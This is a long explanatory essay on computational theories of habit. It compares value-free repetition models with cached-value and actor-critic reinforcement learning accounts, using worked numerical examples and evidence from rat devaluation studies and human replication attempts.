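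Nebe and colleagues designed two tasks in which this choice matters. In one, people chose between pairs of shapes, and each shape appeared equally often on the left and right. They chose some shapes much more often than others but pressed the two keys about equally. A model that attaches strength to key presses therefore predicts no preference between equally rewarding shapes at the end, whereas one that attaches it to shapes predicts a preference for those chosen more often. In the other task, each figure stayed on one side throughout training, but the figures sometimes swapped sides in the test. After a swap, a person with a habit of pressing a key would select the less practised figure, while a person with a habit of choosing a figure would press the other key.

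Modellers also have to decide whether to store single actions or sequences of them. Suppose a person repeats a long sequence that uses four keys equally often. The strengths of the single keys will end up roughly equal, so they will be of little use for predicting the next key. Wagner and colleagues therefore base the strength of a key press on the two presses before it. They calculate how often the participant pressed that key after those two presses, as a share of all the times the two were made in that order. If someone has pressed S and then X 100 times, and followed them with K 90 times and M ten times, the strength of K after S and X is 0.9.

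These counts run from the start of the experiment and never fade, so this participant would have to press M after S and X another 80 times before the two keys were equal. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead, seven times would be enough. Wagner and colleagues found that models explained people's choices better when the habit's influence depended on the number of repetitions than when it was constant.

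## What use is a learner that ignores reward?

A common defence of habits, that they save the effort of planning, applies at least as well to habits based on cached values as to value-free ones. Looking up how often one has taken an action is no quicker than looking up its cached value, and the cached value is a better guide to which action brings reward. Theorists who think repetition is rational have therefore had to find some other benefit.

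### Paying for information

One possible benefit is that repetition makes behaviour depend less on the situation. A driver who turns left every evening doesn't need to know what day it is. A driver who turns right on Fridays has to keep track of the day and act on it. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure how much information about the situation a policy uses:

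I = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / P(a)]

Here P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often the agent takes that action across all situations. If the agent behaves the same way everywhere, π(a|s) equals P(a), so every logarithm is zero and I is zero.

Suppose each unit of information costs the agent 1/β units of reward. The best policy then maximises

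Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − I/β

where Q(s,a) is the expected reward. To find this policy, consider making action a slightly more likely in situation s. Per unit of added probability, expected reward rises by P(s)Q(s,a) and the cost of information rises by P(s) log[π(a|s)/P(a)]/β. (Two more terms arise because π(a|s) is also inside the logarithm and affects P(a), but they cancel.) The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so one action can become more likely only if another becomes less likely. At the best policy no such exchange helps, which means that

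Q(s,a) − (1/β) log[π(a|s)/P(a)]

is the same for every action the agent uses in that situation. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) = P(a) exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₖ P(k) exp(βQ(s,k))

This is the softmax rule with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it overall. Lai and Gershman cap information instead of penalizing it, which leads to the same formula. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (Deng and Haith, 2024) gives the full derivation.

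Suppose the driver should turn left for home on four evenings out of five, and right for football practice on Fridays. The correct turn is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 2.2, so exp(β) is about 9. P(a) and the policy depend on each other, and they are consistent when the driver turns left on 87.5 per cent of evenings. The chance of wrongly turning left on a Friday is then 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.125 × 9) ≈ 0.44.

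| | Softmax on reward alone | Softmax weighted by P(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary evenings | 90% | 98% |
| Correct on Fridays | 90% | 56% |
| Correct overall | 90% | 90% |
| Information used per choice | 0.36 bits | 0.25 bits |

Both policies earn the same reward, but the weighted one uses about 30 per cent less information. It makes seven-eighths of its mistakes on Fridays. If information is penalised more heavily, so that β is below about 1.4, the best policy is to turn left every evening, which means missing every practice.

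This argument depends on the assumption that using information about the situation takes up limited resources. Lai and Gershman think of the limit mainly as one on memory. Deng and Haith suspect that for arm movements it has more to do with the neural resources needed for precision. If using the information took no resources, how often the driver had taken each action in the past would make no difference.

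The argument also assumes several situations. P(a) is an average over all of them, whereas habit strength in the 2019 model is specific to one. If an animal faces the same two levers on every trial, I is zero whatever it does, so an ideal agent would have no reason to keep pressing the old lever after a reversal. In this case, an agent perseverates only if it estimates P(a) from its own past actions. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that does this with a running average, which works like habit strength except that it is shared across situations.

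An estimate of this kind is out of date after a change. Suppose the driver moves house and now needs to turn right every evening. With the old average of 87.5 per cent, a driver who knows the correct turn still has a 44 per cent chance of going left on the first evening, whereas the best policy for the new address would never turn left.

Early mistakes can also last. If both turns seem equally good, the formula makes the chance of each turn equal to its past share. This is the matching rule, which would not have made the most common line length in Thorndike's experiment more common. An early mistake therefore doesn't tend to grow, but nothing corrects it. A driver who has turned left 99 per cent of the time, and hasn't discovered that the other road is faster, will take that road about one evening in 100.

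### Past choices as a prior

The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with P(a) as the prior and exp(βQ) as the likelihood. Some theorists take this literally and treat choosing as a form of inference. In one such framework, active inference, the agent infers which actions are likely to bring about the observations it prefers. *Decision, Inference, and Information* gives the probability of an action as proportional to a habitual prior times exp(−γG), where G is lower for better actions. The prior has more influence when γ is low.

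Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing control*, build the prior from counts of past choices. Their agent keeps a count for each course of action in each context and adds up to 1 whenever it takes that course, whatever reward follows. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of representing beliefs about unknown probabilities. Suppose the counts for two levers start at 1 and the agent presses the left one 18 times, adding 1 each time. The counts are then 19 and 1, and the prior for left is about 0.95. If they had started at 100, they would be 118 and 100, and the prior would be only about 0.54. The agent therefore forms habits faster when the starting counts are lower.

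Planning supplies the likelihood, and its influence depends on how clearly it favours one action. Suppose the prior is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, but planning favours right. If planning alone would give right a probability of 0.95, the combined probability of right is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If planning would give it only 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.14. The habit is equally strong in both cases, but it decides the choice only when the agent is unsure which action is better, so no separate arbiter is needed.

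In simulations, Schwöbel and colleagues varied how reliably the better of two levers gave a reward, and swapped which lever was better after 100 trials. When the better lever always gave a reward, agents adapted in under ten trials. As rewards became less reliable, adaptation took longer, until agents failed to switch within the next 100 trials. This was partly because they were slower to notice the swap, and partly because the levers' expected rewards differed less, which gave the prior more weight. Giving the prior more weight for this reason isn't always sensible. An agent that knows for certain that one lever gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent should always press the first, but because the difference is small, habit can still influence its choice.

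Habits helped while the rewards stayed the same. In a pair of example runs, a fast habit learner pressed the better lever on 94 per cent of training trials and a slow one on 80 per cent. This benefit arises partly because the agents pick actions at random in proportion to the combined probabilities, so the prior makes their choices less noisy, much as a higher β would. An agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward would benefit less from habits. But in the first 15 trials after the better lever changed, the fast habit learner chose the new one 7 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the slow one.

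Gradual change can be worse than sudden change for an agent with habits. In *An Active Inference Perspective on Habit Learning* (Schwöbel, Marković and Kiebel, 2019), the chances of reward drifted so that the better option changed after 100 trials. No single outcome was very surprising, so the agent with habits treated the situation as unchanged and kept choosing the worse option. The agent without habits switched soon after the better option changed.

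An agent can also treat its own behaviour as evidence about the world. Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is connected*, simulated an agent that guessed the colour of a card and decided whether to trust an adviser. Each decision to trust raised the count for trusting. Because the agent's model also linked trusting the adviser to the adviser being trustworthy, a habit of trusting supported the belief that the adviser was trustworthy. When the agent had less confidence in its feedback and more in its own actions, it could become stuck in a false belief despite contrary evidence.

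More generally, past choices may add no evidence beyond the rewards that led to them. Suppose the driver turned left 50 times because the evenings went well. Those evenings have already raised the expected reward of turning left, so counting the 50 turns as a further reason uses the same evidence twice. The count is more useful if the driver has forgotten the evenings or can't work out the expected reward in time, because it still reflects earlier judgements. Even then, it helps only if those judgements were good and the circumstances haven't changed.

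### A simple default

*Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2014) suggests that habits form because an agent should rely more on a simple model once it has proved accurate enough. This follows from Bayesian model comparison, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, make the trade-off explicit using the minimum description length principle. According to this principle, the best account of some data is the one that minimises the length of the account plus the length of the corrections it needs. Their data are the agent's own behaviour. The agent has a full policy π, which chooses its actions, and a default policy π₀, which predicts them. Training maximises

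E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where E[R] is expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the default, L(π|π₀) is how far the full policy departs from it, and λ sets the weight on simplicity. In this formula, reward affects the default only through the behaviour of the full policy. The default is therefore similar to a value-free habit, although it also drops distinctions that cost more to encode than they are worth.

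In one simulation, a neural network learned to walk to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often. After the researchers removed the part that computed the full policy, the remaining default ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent place. In another simulation, agents trained with the simplicity penalty needed fewer trials to find the shortest route to new goals in the same maze than agents trained without it. This benefit depends on new goals sharing something with old ones. If a new task required the opposite of the usual response, the agent would have to overcome its default. The default and full networks were also the same size, so the default was simpler but took just as much computation to run.

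A default based on repetition is also steady when rewards fluctuate. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 on 70 per cent of trials and an alternative always yields 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, three unrewarded trials in a row lower the first action's cached value from 0.7 to 0.36, so the alternative looks better. A value-free habit would have grown slightly stronger over those trials and favoured staying. However, a cached value with a learning rate of 0.02 would fall only to 0.66, so an agent can get the same steadiness without ignoring reward. Both approaches would make the agent slower to respond if the action really had stopped yielding reward.

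Habits might also reduce the computation that planning requires. *How Habit Learning Guides Planning* proposes that habits guide which possible futures a planner explores, and how far. In a maze experiment, people seemed to use learned habits this way when planning. A mistaken habit would do less damage in this role, because the planner could still reject what it suggested, but the planner might never consider a better route.

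### Do brains learn this way?

Even if repetition is useful, brains might get the same benefits in other ways. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, simulated agents that save time by reusing the results of earlier planning. This works as long as the agent's preferences and the consequences of its actions stay the same. But the stored results depend on expected outcomes, so these habits are not value-free. Habits can also act as priors without being value-free. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, treat habits as priors but train them with reward.

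Lai and Gershman tested policy compression on 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. People favoured the keys they pressed most often across pictures, and did so more strongly under time pressure. This fits the idea that people simplify their policies when it is harder to attend to the situation. But a key that is correct for two of the three pictures also earns more reward on average, so someone who had lost track of the pictures could favour it for that reason, without keeping a record of how often they had pressed it.

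It is also possible that brains learn by repetition even though it brings no benefit. If connections between neurons follow the Hebbian rule, habits could form as a by-product of that rule, even when they reduce the animal's reward.

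## Can repetition explain actions that continue after their reward loses its value?

Rats that have had a lot of practice pressing a lever for food sometimes keep pressing it when they no longer want the food. Psychologists have treated this as a standard sign of habit since the early 1980s. According to a value-free model, these rats keep pressing because they have pressed the lever so often before. However, long practice does not always have this effect in rats, and the effect has been very hard to show in people.

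### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and the others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than rats with an aversion to the free food. All the rats had been ill, and the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference must have come from what the rats had learned about the lever and its food.

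In 1982, Adams reported that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued their food. Rats with more training, who had made 500 rewarded presses, pressed just as much after devaluation as rats whose food was still good.

*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a later experiment which suggests that long practice also makes pressing depend on the surroundings. After long training, rats pressed less when they were moved to a different but familiar box. After short training, devaluation had the same effect in either box.

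### A worked example

To see how repetition could produce Adams's result, suppose that

drive to press = 3 × value advantage + 4 × habit strength

and that the chance of pressing at each opportunity is 1/(1 + exp(−drive)), which is the softmax rule for two options. The value advantage is how much better the goal-directed learner expects pressing to be than leaving the lever alone. Let it be 0.8 while the food is good and −0.8 once the rat dislikes it, and let α be 0.1.

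| Presses in training | Habit strength | Chance of pressing, food still good | Chance of pressing, food devalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 98% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.99 | nearly 100% | 83% |

While the food is good, the two rats behave almost identically. After devaluation, the goal-directed learner in both rats favours leaving the lever alone, but in the well-practised rat, habit outweighs it. Habit starts to outweigh it after about nine presses. Adams's rats had far more practice, so a lower learning rate would suit them better. With α = 0.005, a rat has a 30 per cent chance of pressing for devalued food after 100 presses, and a 78 per cent chance after 500.

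The table would look the same if the habit were a cached value and every press in training had brought a reward of 1, so the test alone is not enough to tell the two theories apart.

The theories do differ in how fast pressing declines during the test. Each unrewarded press reduces the cached value by a tenth, so after five of them the well-practised rat's chance of pressing falls from 83 per cent to about half. Habit strength falls only when the rat does something other than press, and the same drop takes a few dozen opportunities. But a cached value with a lower learning rate would also decline slowly, so the speed of the decline can distinguish the theories only if researchers know the learning rate.

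### Free food

The same calculation applies to contingency degradation. Suppose free food makes pressing pointless, and the effort of pressing gives it a value advantage of −0.5. The rat that had pressed five times now presses 53 per cent of the time, and the rat that had pressed 50 times presses 92 per cent of the time.

Perez and Dickinson describe two experiments on rats that had learned to press for food. In one, Hammond made food as likely after a second without a press as after a press, and the rats pressed less. They may have done so only because they were busy eating. Balleine and Dickinson controlled for this by giving some rats free food of the kind they were earning and others a different kind. The rats pressed less when the two foods were the same, which suggests they noticed that pressing no longer made a difference.

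Degradation might distinguish cached values from habit strengths better than devaluation does, because the animal keeps receiving food and its cached values can change. If a learner stores one value for pressing and another for not pressing, free food will raise the value of not pressing until the two are equal. Free food does not change a habit strength unless the animal starts to press less. This comparison works only if the learner stores a value for not pressing, which not every reward-based theory of habit includes.

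### Ratio and interval schedules

How the lever pays out also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of bringing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a wait, and the next press collects it. Suppose a rat doubles its pressing from 30 to 60 times a minute. If one press in ten brings food, the rat's earnings double from three pellets a minute to six. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for interval schedules:

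Y = B / (tB + a)

Here Y is the rate of food, B is the rate of pressing, t is the average wait and a is a constant. With an average wait of 20 seconds (a third of a minute) and a = 1, doubling the rate of pressing raises the rate of food only from 2.7 to 2.9 pellets a minute.

The first attempts to show a devaluation effect on lever pressing all used interval schedules, and all failed. Adams and Dickinson succeeded with a ratio schedule. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared the schedules directly. In one comparison they matched how often a press brought food, and in another they matched how much food the rats received per minute. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing in rats on the ratio schedule but not in rats on the interval schedule.

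If repetition alone determined habit strength, the rats on the interval schedule should have had weaker habits, not stronger ones, because they pressed more slowly. A value-free model therefore has to explain the result through its goal-directed learner or its arbiter. The arbiter in the 2019 model of Miller and colleagues could do this, because it gives the habit more weight when different actions have similar expected outcomes, and on an interval schedule, pressing quickly and pressing slowly earn almost the same amount of food. Perez and Dickinson argue that the model produces the schedule effect only by adding arbitrary assumptions.

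### The correlation between pressing and food

In Perez and Dickinson's own theory, goal-directed control depends on the correlation between how fast an animal responds and how fast rewards arrive. Their simulated rat remembers the last 400 seconds as 20 samples of 20 seconds each. It counts the presses and rewards in each sample and calculates

g = cov(presses, rewards) / (s₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two counts. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that it remembers four samples with 5, 10, 15 and 20 presses. If they brought 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets, g is 1. If they brought 2, 3, 3 and 2, as might happen on an interval schedule, g is 0.

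The chance of pressing rises with Ig + h, where g is the strength of goal-directed control and h is habit strength. I is 1 if the animal wants the food and 0 after complete devaluation, so any pressing that h produces can continue after the food loses its value. These habits are not value-free, because rewarded presses raise h and unrewarded ones lower it.

In this theory, long training both strengthens the habit and weakens goal-directed control. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so the number of presses hardly varies between samples and the correlation between pressing and reward falls. In a value-free model with fixed weights, the whole effect of training comes from the growth of the habit.

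Some evidence from people supports the theory. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation*, published in 2020, reports that people responded more on ratio schedules than on interval schedules even when the rewards matched. Responding did not differ between two types of interval schedule that had similar correlations but different chances of reward.

Other results are harder to interpret. DeRusso and colleagues trained mice on interval schedules in which the wait was either fixed or variable. On both schedules, pressing faster makes equally little difference to overall earnings, but only the mice with variable waits became insensitive to devaluation. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* treats this as evidence against the correlation account. Perez and Dickinson reply that animals with a fixed wait slow down after each reward and speed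 up as the next one approaches, so pressing and reward remain correlated over short periods. Their theory predicts that, after long training, rats will press equally fast on ratio and interval schedules. In many experiments, however, a difference in pressing rates persists. Perez and Dickinson attribute this to interval schedules rewarding animals for pausing between presses.

### Two levers, two foods

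Long practice doesn't always make actions insensitive to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats 20 sessions with two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Other rats had a single lever for one of the foods and received the other food free at the same rate. After devaluation, the rats with one lever pressed as much as before. The rats with two levers pressed less on the lever whose food they now disliked, even when it was the only lever in the box.

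The 2019 update rule accounts for part of this. When a rat can choose between two levers, each press on one weakens the habit of pressing the other. If it presses them equally often, both habit strengths will be around 0.5. With the weights from the worked example, its chance of pressing for devalued food is 40 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a rat that has only ever had one lever.

But Holland found that the number of foods matters too. He gave rats long training with two responses, which earned different foods for some rats and the same food for others. Only the rats that earned different foods remained sensitive to devaluation. Both groups practised two responses, so differences in habit strength are unlikely to explain the result. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, rats that earn the same food from either response keep receiving it when they switch, so the correlation between each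 response and the food is close to zero. The 2019 arbiter could also explain the result if it compares which foods the actions bring as well as how good they are.

Explanations based on cached values have a similar problem. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an animal with two equally good options keeps planning even after long training, because its cached values never clearly favour one of them. This fits Kosaki and Dickinson's result, but the same reasoning seems to apply when two responses earn the same food, and in that case Holland's rats became insensitive to devaluation. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* also reports devaluation effects after two-lever training that differ from the earlier pattern, so the evidence is not entirely consistent.

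### Failures to train habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that extra practice makes people insensitive to devaluation too. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. Participants with three days of practice kept pressing for that snack, while those with only one day pressed less.

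In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce such an effect. Two of their experiments closely copied Tricomi's.

| Task | Participants | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
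| Pressing keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

The experimenters devalued a shock or noise by disconnecting the electrode or removing the earpiece that delivered it. In the coin task, they told people that some coins would now lose them points. In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and extra training did not reliably make them less sensitive to the devaluation. The shock and noise experiments were inconclusive about whether training had any effect. In the other three, the data were about four times as likely under a model in which training did not change the effect of devaluation as under one in which it did.

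De Wit and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Tricomi's result was different. First, Tricomi's participants read on the first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later. In the new experiments, everyone saw the instruction again on each day of training. Second, the original study took place in a brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to weaken goal-directed control.

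A simple repetition model has trouble explaining these results. The following predictions use the weights from the worked example and assume that the New York participants made half their presses for each snack. With α = 0.001, the chance of pressing for the devalued snack should be about 51 per cent after one day and 82 per cent after three. With α = 0.01, both groups should have full-strength habits and an 83 per cent chance of pressing. The model then predicts no effect of extra training, but it also predicts that both groups should largely ignore the devaluation, and neither did.

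### When the reward is still worth having

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews two further attempts to repeat Tricomi's result. Pool and colleagues ran the experiment in several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues ran it in a scanner. In both studies, after people ate their fill of one snack, those trained for one day and those trained for three cut back on it by similar amounts.

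The researchers sorted participants by how much their pressing changed and found that most people in both groups had barely adjusted. They concluded that the task produces habits in many people after a single day, which would explain why extra training made no difference.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these people still wanted the snack. A participant might be saving food for later, might have stopped eating before they were full, or might press because there was nothing else to do. In their own experiment, 107 students earned gold bars and diamonds that stood for money, until a message announced that gold would cost them money. Again, extra training did not make people less sensitive to the change. But this time most participants clearly adjusted, including 77 per cent of those with three days of training and 56 per cent of those with one. It is hard to see why more practice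 would leave fewer people with habits if the task produced them in a single day.

People's ratings of the rewards are also evidence that weak devaluation explains some of the persistence. Those whose liking for gold and diamonds differed less after the announcement also changed their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the snack data. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably doesn't explain all of the persistence, though it could explain much of it if the ratings are a poor measure of what people wanted.

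The worked example shows that weak devaluation could easily be mistaken for habit. Suppose the rat that has pressed only five times dislikes the food only a little, so that its value advantage is −0.3 instead of −0.8. Its chance of pressing rises from 32 to 68 per cent, although its habit is no stronger.

Animal experiments may have the same problem. Eder and Dignath (2019) argue in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that food paired with illness often keeps some of its value, because a rat can start refusing the food before the rat's aversion is complete.

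They also describe their own experiment, in which people pressed keys to earn two lemonades. A symbol that people had learned to associate with one lemonade made them press more for that lemonade. The experimenters then made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink what they earned straight away, the symbol for the bad lemonade no longer had this effect. When they could take the drinks home in bottles, the effect disappeared at first but came back later in the test. This suggests that whether people respond to devaluation depends on whether they will have to consume the reward. But this influence isn't a habit built by repetition, because participants had never practised pressing the keys while looking at the symbols.

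### Habits that people override

Another possibility is that training builds habits in people, but they override them when they have a reason to. De Wit and colleagues consider this explanation for their healthy participants and conclude that current devaluation tasks mainly measure goal-directed control. They also note that people's model-free scores on a common decision task don't predict how they respond to devaluation. In their Amsterdam snack experiment, people with more practice were more likely to say they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, but they were just as sensitive to devaluation as those with less practice. Practice may therefore have made pressing more automatic without making it harder to stop.

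If habits are ready before goal-directed control can stop them, they should appear when people have to hurry. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a forced-response task, in which the experimenter controls how long people have to prepare each response. According to a summary by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people responded habitually when they had to act quickly, but the same people showed goal-directed control when they had more time. The race model of Zhang and colleagues predicts this pattern because it gives a practised action a head start.

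Time limits do not always reveal a habit, however. In the coin task, each symbol stayed on screen for only a second, and extra training still made no difference. The Amsterdam participants also took a test in which each picture appeared for 0.8 seconds. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other, and training had no reliable effect. These limits may have been too long, but unless a theory specifies in advance how short the limit must be, its defenders can explain any failure this way.

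Even a clear result under time pressure does not show whether repetition or reward built the habit, because the response people practise most in training is normally also the correct one.

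## Why do critics doubt that habits are stored reward values?

The prevailing view in neuroscience is that reward builds habits, and that a habit is a cached (stored) value. Critics argue that a cached value is the wrong kind of thing to be a habit, and that the evidence for cached values in people is weaker than it first appeared.

### Habits as model-free learning

The view that habits are stored reward values gets much of its appeal from how neurons that release dopamine behave. They fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a signal reliably comes before the reward, they fire at the signal instead.

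Prediction errors in a model-free learner move in the same way. Suppose a rat presses a lever, hears food drop into a tray and goes to the tray to eat. Both actions start with a value of 0, the food is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial, the only prediction error occurs when the rat eats, and it raises the value of going to the tray to 0.5. On the second trial, an earlier error occurs when the rat hears the food drop, because going to the tray is now worth 0.5. This earlier error raises the value of pressing to 0.25, while the error when the rat eats falls from 1 to 0.5.

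Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, pointed out that such theories were incomplete, because psychologists had long believed that at least two systems control action. Later that year, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, they matched the two systems to the two kinds of reinforcement learning. The habit system caches values, and the goal-directed system plans with a model. This would explain why a well-practised rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

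Studies of brain damage supported the match. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, learn fairly normally to press a lever. But both these rats and rats that have lost the dopamine supply to this region remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. These results suggest that habits depend on dopamine there, but they don't suggest that the dopamine carries a reward prediction error.

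The theory also specifies which system acts when the two disagree. Each system estimates how uncertain its values are, and the more certain one supplies the value for each action. The planner makes better use of limited experience. Once the animal has found food in the tray, the planner can immediately work out that pressing is worthwhile, whereas the cache passes this information back one step at a time. But planning is prone to error, and the theory assumes that each further step adds more. Some uncertainty always remains in both systems, because the world may change and old experience gradually becomes less relevant.

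Suppose the planner's uncertainty is 0.005 plus 0.01 for each step to the food. Going to the tray is one step away, so its uncertainty is 0.015. Pressing is two steps away, so its uncertainty is 0.025. Early in training, the cache's uncertainty might be 0.05 for both actions, so the planner controls both. If practice reduces the cache's uncertainty to 0.02, the cache takes over pressing but not going to the tray.

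In simulations, Daw and colleagues reproduced the effect of long training that Adams had found in rats. The simulated rats also stayed goal-directed when they could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because they had less experience with each action, which made the cache less reliable relative to planning. Their trips to the tray also stayed sensitive to devaluation, as in the example, although there is less evidence for this in real rats.

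### The two-step task

Devaluation gives researchers one chance to see what controls a person's behaviour. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that tests this on every trial (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, which pay money with probabilities that drift between 25 and 75 per cent.

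Trials with a rare transition distinguish a planner from a model-free learner. Suppose both screens have a value of 0.5, and the player chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the blue screen rises to 0.6. A planner now values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.57, so it prefers B, the symbol it did not choose. A model-free learner raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.6 because choosing A ended in a win, so it prefers A.

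| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner | Value-free habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |

These are tendencies, and a person may show more than one of them. Researchers therefore fit a weight w to each person's choices:

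value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

The 17 participants each played 201 trials and had a median w of 0.39. In the example, this gives A a value of about 0.57 and B about 0.53, so the choice would narrowly favor A, as the cached values do. Later studies have found a similar mixture. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), for example, the average weight was 0.63.

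In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman report simulations in which planners earned no more than model-free learners. Players therefore have little financial reason to plan, so a player's weight in this task does not measure how well they can plan.

Participants in the 2011 study also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won. A planner combined with a value-free habit would produce both this tendency and the planner's pattern in the table. But it wouldn't explain why participants were generally more likely to repeat a choice after a win. This overall effect of winning is the task's main evidence for learning from reward without a model. The effect doesn't look much like a habit, though, because Daw and colleagues found no sign that habitual control grew during the session. They had expected this, since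 the chances of winning kept changing.

### Should a habit depend on expected reward?

Theorists often describe a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response, but then model it as a stored reward value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, for instance, refers to stimulus-response associations, but its simulated animals choose by comparing expected rewards.

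Stored reward values and repetition can favour different actions. Suppose someone has chosen one option 1,000 times and won half the time, and has chosen a second option 50 times and won 80 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cached values are around 0.5 and 0.8, so the supposed habit system favours the option with far less practice. In the 2005 theory, practice makes the cached values more certain and so more likely to control behaviour, but it gives an often-repeated action no advantage over one that brings more reward.

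Critics also object that stored values fall when reward stops, whereas a habit should persist. The driver's stored value for turning left falls as fast after six years at the old house as after six months.

A cached value can last a long time if its learning rate is low, which weakens this objection. Wood and Rünger's definition requires only that a habit does not respond to short-term changes in goals, and a slowly falling value meets that requirement. The two theories differ more clearly on whether a habit ends when its rewards disappoint or when behaviour changes.

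### Learning from reward without storing action values

Both objections assume that a model-free learner stores a value for each action. As Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain, it can store a policy instead. In an actor-critic model, one part, the critic, learns how much reward to expect in a situation. The other part, the actor, stores a preference for each action there. For a choice that leads straight to a reward r, a simple version is

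δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

p ← p + αδ

where V is the critic's expectation, p is the preference for the action just taken and δ is the reward prediction error. The softmax rule turns the preferences into choices, so the learner does not consult V when it acts. This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, with the prediction error in place of satisfaction. Bornstein and Daw (2011), in *Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia*, cite studies of rats and people that fit a division of the striatum into an actor in the upper part and a critic in the lower part.

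Such a learner can keep a preference after the reward has gone. Suppose a rat has two levers, only one of which delivers food, and both learning rates are 0.1. After about 100 choices, its preference for the food lever is about 3 higher than for the other, so with β = 1 it chooses that lever 95 per cent of the time. When the food stops, V falls from almost 1 towards 0, and each unrewarded choice lowers V and the preference for the chosen lever by the same amount. The gap between the preferences therefore shrinks by at most 1 in total. Once V reaches 0, neither lever causes a prediction error, and the rat goes on choosing the old lever almost nine times in ten. With cached values, both levers' values would end up at 0 and the rat would choose at random.

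The preference would fade if pressing took effort or if the other lever began to deliver food. But the example shows that a habit trained entirely by reward can outlast the reward without any stored action values. The habit still isn't value-free. Once V is close to 1, another press for food adds almost nothing to the preference, whereas in a value-free model the habit can keep growing.

Daw and colleagues suggest a version that comes closer to a value-free habit. They found in brain scans that a signal in the striatum, which researchers had attributed to model-free learning, also reflected planning. They propose that a planner's prediction errors might help train the actor, which would then "memorize the recommendations of a model-based planner". The habit learner in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model does much the same by recording the planner's choices. The two would be hard to tell apart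 from behaviour while the planner kept choosing well.

### Do model-free learners form stronger habits?

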